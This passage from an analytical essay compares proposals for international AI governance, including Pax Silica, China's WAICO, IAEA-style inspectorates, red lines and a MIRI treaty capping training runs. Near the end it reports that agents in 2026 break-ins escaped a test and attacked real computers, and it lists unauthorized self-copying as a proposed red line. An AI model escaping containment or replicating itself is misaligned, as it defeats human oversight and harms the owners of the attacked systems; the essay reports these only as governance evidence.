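The United States instead seeks to sell other countries American technology and to cooperate in small groups. The main group is Pax Silica, which the United States started in late 2025 to secure supplies of chips and critical minerals. IAPP's *China promotes AI sovereignty and open models* counts 24 signatories. On 15 November 2026, the United States and nine partners, including India, Japan, South Korea and Britain, signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technology and infrastructure, according to ANI's *Trump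 Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. None of the declaration's published aims would limit how a lab trains its models.

Singapore signed as well. On the same day, the US Commerce Department announced the rule restricting chip exports to Singapore and other countries. Joining a small group evidently doesn't give a country much say over the rules its most powerful member makes.

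### What scholars add to the case against

Critics usually complain that the UN is slow. Chatham House, a foreign policy institute in London, adds that consensus pushes negotiators towards the lowest common denominator. Each government can remove the sentence it likes least, and the remaining text may require almost nothing. Critics made this complaint about the Global Digital Compact.

Consensus has been hard to reach even on narrow subjects. Nabil gives the example of weapons that choose their own targets. A 2023 UN resolution on these weapons only stressed the need to understand and address the problem. It passed, but without the support of some of the most important military powers. India and Russia were among the five countries that voted against it, and China, Israel and Turkey were among the eight that abstained.

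Nabil also thinks one global agency would lack focus. Autonomous weapons are an arms control issue, facial recognition is a human rights issue, and access to computing power is a development issue, and different experts and institutions deal with each. He would rather give existing UN bodies specific AI tasks than create a new agency without a clear mandate.

Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp weighed the same choice in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020). They found that a central body could have more political influence, avoid duplicated effort and stop governments from choosing whichever forum has the weakest rules. But countries are less likely to join if the rules are strict, and lenient rules achieve little. A badly designed central body could also be worse than several separate ones, because governments would find it hard to replace.

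Much of this argument counts against any international agreement on AI, not just a universal one. Chatham House says China can't accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential model parameters and training processes, and that the United States sees no reason to bind its industry through an international agreement when it can regulate at home. Both obstacles would remain even if only those two countries were negotiating.

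### China's world organisation

In July 2025, China proposed its own body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with headquarters in Shanghai. Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2026). By November the number had risen to 38 and China's legislature had ratified the agreement, according to a ministry briefing reported in *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization, With 38 Founding Members* (Mchunu, 2026).

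SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* describes WAICO as open to any state, with a Council that makes the decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. The organisation will train people, match countries that need AI with those that supply it, and support the UN's work. RCC also lists harmonising technical standards among WAICO's functions. The members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, and by a Chinese estimate they have nearly half of the world's population.

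No EU country or major Western democracy has joined Waico. India also stayed out, as Outlook Business' *China's New AI Governance Body Explained* notes, though it signed the Pax Silica declaration. In October, China invited the European Commission to join, and in November its ambassador in Washington invited the United States, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*.

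WAICO offers developing countries things they have asked for. President Xi Jinping promised 5,000 training places over five years. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* reports that at the organisation's first summit, in Beijing, an Iranian official called for affordable access to models and computing power for all countries and criticised "unilateral coercive measures". Iran has particular reasons to complain because it is under American sanctions, but many other governments want the same access.

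Alvin Wang Graylin and colleagues describe two readings of WAICO. In the first, China wants to set standards and make other countries dependent on its technology before the UN agrees on anything binding. In the second, WAICO's training programmes complement the UN's plans, and the two could be combined. Graylin himself thinks the first reading is right about China's intentions and the second is right about what the organisation will do. He recommends that Western countries take part as observers.

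Others are less impressed. Kendra Schaefer, who follows Chinese technology policy, says in DigiChina's *Forum* that China's earlier attempts to found such organisations haven't been very successful. She finds this offer more attractive than most but wants to see a broader range of members. Xi presents "human control" as a basic principle, but Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) says that in China it effectively means control by Communist Party bodies such as the internet regulator.

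WAICO is open to all states, but China proposed it, hosts it, and has nearly all of its members' frontier labs. Supporters of universal rules say that AI producers write rules to suit themselves, and that argument applies to WAICO too. So far, nothing in the published descriptions of WAICO would require a Chinese lab to change how it trains a model.

### Institutional designs

Lewis Ho and ten co-authors, including Bengio, described four possible institutions in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023). A Commission on Frontier AI would build scientific agreement about risks and benefits. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. A Frontier AI Collaborative would bring governments and companies together to develop advanced AI and share it with countries that lack it. An AI Safety Project would give researchers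 computing power and access to models for large-scale safety research.

The UN's scientific panel already does some of the commission's work. A joint laboratory is further off, and Nabil doubts that the UN should run it. A few countries and companies have most of the expertise, so he thinks a group of them could run it better.

In 2021, Chesterman proposed an inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Its members would share the benefits of AI in return for a promise not to turn it into a weapon. He lists serious problems with this idea. Nuclear technology uses specific materials, while "AI" covers a huge range of software. Technology companies have no seat in most international organisations, so he sees a choice between giving them one and breaking them up. Governments founded the IAEA with Hiroshima and Nagasaki in recent memory, but AI has caused nothing comparable.

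The Global Call for AI Red Lines, published in September 2025, asks for bans on particular uses and behaviours of AI. More than 200 AI researchers, former heads of state and other prominent people signed it. Possible red lines include giving AI control of nuclear weapons and letting a system copy itself without permission. The signatories wanted governments to agree on limits, with real enforcement, by the end of 2026. By early December, governments had not reached such an agreement.

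A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit, goes much further. Aaron Scher and three colleagues published it in November 2025 to stop anyone from building superintelligence until people know how to do so safely. The United States and China would lead the coalition enforcing it. The treaty would cap training runs at 10^24 operations, fewer than today's largest runs use. Members would track chips in clusters as small as the equivalent of a few dozen H100s and forbid some research on better algorithms. They could also act against countries outside the treaty that kept building, if necessary by disabling their hardware, so the rules would affect even countries that had no part in writing them.

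| Design | Function | Necessary members | What the labs must accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific body | Assess evidence and warn governments | None in particular, though wide membership adds credibility | Questions, and access to unpublished results if it is to be useful |
| Standards and certification body | Write standards and check that countries apply them | Home states of the labs, or very large markets | National rules based on the standards |
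| Inspectorate | Check what labs and data centres declare | United States, China and other countries with large data centres | Visits and records of training runs |
| Joint laboratory | Do safety research, or build models for wider use | A few countries with money and computing power | Sharing models and expertise, perhaps facing a public competitor |
| Ban on named uses | Forbid uses such as designing biological weapons | Home states to bind labs, all states to bind users | Safeguards and checks on customers |
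| Treaty halting superintelligence | Cap training and restrict related research | United States, China and the chip-producing countries, later anyone with many chips | Giving up their main research goal |
| WAICO | Train people, share technology and align standards | China | Nothing so far |

The designs that are easiest to open to every country impose the fewest requirements on the labs. A scientific body, for example, can include anyone because it sets no binding rules. The designs that would change frontier training depend on far fewer members, and a universal forum can't make those members agree.

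A forum open to all UN members would still leave out Taiwan, which manufactures nearly all advanced AI chips but hasn't had a seat at the UN since 1971. A treaty on chips would need Taiwan's cooperation, but China would object to treating Taiwan as a state.

### What the disagreement depends on

#### How soon could severe harm come?

If Dario Amodei's or Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasts are roughly right, AI could become far more dangerous before the UN finishes its review of the Global Digital Compact in 2027 or 2028. In that case, only a small group of states could act in time. If the danger is decades away, a slow process does less harm, and there is time to win wide support.

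The break-ins of 2026, the best physical evidence so far, show that agents can escape a test and attack real computers, but not that they could cause a catastrophe. Nabil wrote before those incidents that experts still disagreed about long-term risks, and advised the UN to work on clearer problems. His claim about the experts has held up less well than his advice. Forecasts of superintelligence are still guesses, and many of the best-known come from people who sell AI or campaign against it.

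A short timeline doesn't guarantee that a small group will succeed, either. The United States and China have talked about AI on and off since 2024 without agreeing on any rule for their labs. Chatham House suspects that durable rules will come only after a crisis, once doing nothing becomes politically harder than cooperating. If so, it would help to have a draft beforehand, because an inspection system would be hard to design in the first weeks after a disaster.

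#### Would a few states be enough?

A few states would probably be enough to make a rule on frontier training today, since two countries have about nine-tenths of the known supercomputing power and a handful of others make the chips.

An agreement among a few states would not be enough for a rule on how people use AI. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. It soon ranked among the top three on one index of performance. Its 2.8 trillion parameters, compressed to half a byte each, take up 1.4 terabytes and would fit in the memory of about eighteen H100 chips, which a university or a well-funded criminal group could afford. Even if the United States and China agreed to restrict the model, they could not recall the copies.

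#### Can countries outside a deal spoil it?

Graylin and colleagues report that Chinese labs still train frontier models largely on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which they access through partners abroad. The countries that host these chips may have no frontier lab, but they already affect the balance between the United States and China. Labs could easily avoid a limit on training that didn't cover those countries.

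Countries outside a small agreement would still need chips from suppliers inside it. A government without large data centres can complain about a deal, refuse to sign it or vote against it at the UN, but it can't train a frontier model. For now, probably only a dozen or two countries could undermine the agreement. That number will rise if training gets cheaper or China starts exporting good chips, so the agreement would need to add members over time.

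#### Does a say in the rules improve compliance?

The claim that states comply more with rules they helped make has weaker evidence than its supporters suggest. In a laboratory experiment that the economists Pedro Dal Bó, Andrew Foster and Louis Putterman published in 2010, players cooperated more under a rule they had voted for than under the same rule when a computer imposed it. But the players were students with small sums at stake. More than 130 countries agreed on the global minimum tax, and the United States still left after its government changed.

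High compliance with a treaty can also be misleading. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that states comply with most treaties because the treaties require little more than the states would have done anyway.

A few countries can sometimes write rules that nearly everyone follows. The G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to fight money laundering. It has about forty members, but more than 200 countries and territories have committed to its standards, and most of these had no part in writing them. A country that falls short may appear on a public "grey list", which makes foreign banks more wary of it. Critics say some governments pass the required laws but barely apply them.

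An AI agreement would need both pressure and consent. Pressure seems able to work without consent when outsiders can see what a country is doing and have something it needs. Consent probably matters more for things that nobody can force, such as reporting an incident promptly or passing on a tip about a hidden data centre.

### Starting with the states that matter most

Guterres, the best-known advocate of rules for all, accepts that the leading countries may need to move first. He told reporters in September that the countries with the most frontier AI capacity should get in touch, exchange information and agree on some common guardrails. He wanted this followed "at the right moment" by a serious international summit of governments, companies, scientists and civil society, according to Business Standard's *UN chief urges AI rivals to cooperate, warns against 'race on safety'*.

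The first rules could be quite technical. Graylin describes a proposal from a conference session in Shanghai for countries to keep their own laws but agree on ways to connect them. They would use the same AI incident categories, reporting form and thresholds for raising an alarm. They could also share sets of tests and accept each other's results. Several people he met there voiced unprompted support for an international standard for safety evaluation along the lines of the IAEA, possibly linked to the UN.

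He cites the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 as a precedent. American and Soviet warships had been following each other closely and sometimes colliding. The two navies agreed to keep a safe distance, signal what they were about to do and stop simulating attacks on each other's ships, and their officers met regularly to discuss complaints. The two countries remained enemies, but the agreement worked without much trust because each captain could see whether the other ship was keeping to it. A lab's training run is much harder to observe, so the agreement is a better model for incident reports than for limits on training.

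An open invitation would not be enough to bring in other countries, because the founders would have written the rules to suit themselves and latecomers could only accept them or stay out. India has refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because it lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to everyone else. An AI agreement that let two countries keep the most powerful models while limiting everyone else's would raise the same objection.

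The founders could reduce the problem by setting a date when new members can reopen the text. They could also offer new members benefits from the start, such as a right to be told about incidents or help with testing models. The fund for poorer countries helped the Montreal Protocol in a similar way. The founders would give up little by making these promises, compared with accepting a limit on training, and Australia or Brazil would have a reason to support rules it didn't write.

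The American government may accept the first stage of this plan but refuse the second. It talks to China about AI and signs declarations with chosen partners, but Kratsios has said that the dialogue with China must not drift towards global governance. He objects to opening the rules to everyone, especially through the UN. China is more likely to support wider membership, though perhaps through its own organisation in Shanghai.

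The subject of the first rules would also matter. In July Xi made his first known public reference to losing control of AI, as Rebecca Arcesati, another specialist on Chinese technology, notes in the DigiChina forum. But Graylin's contacts suggest that Chinese regulators would show little interest in proposals about loss of control. Proposals to stop criminals and terrorists from using AI for hacking or for biological and chemical weapons might succeed, and Americans could support them too. Governments could therefore agree on a rule against AI-designed weapons and open it to every country, while leaving the labs free to train whatever they like.
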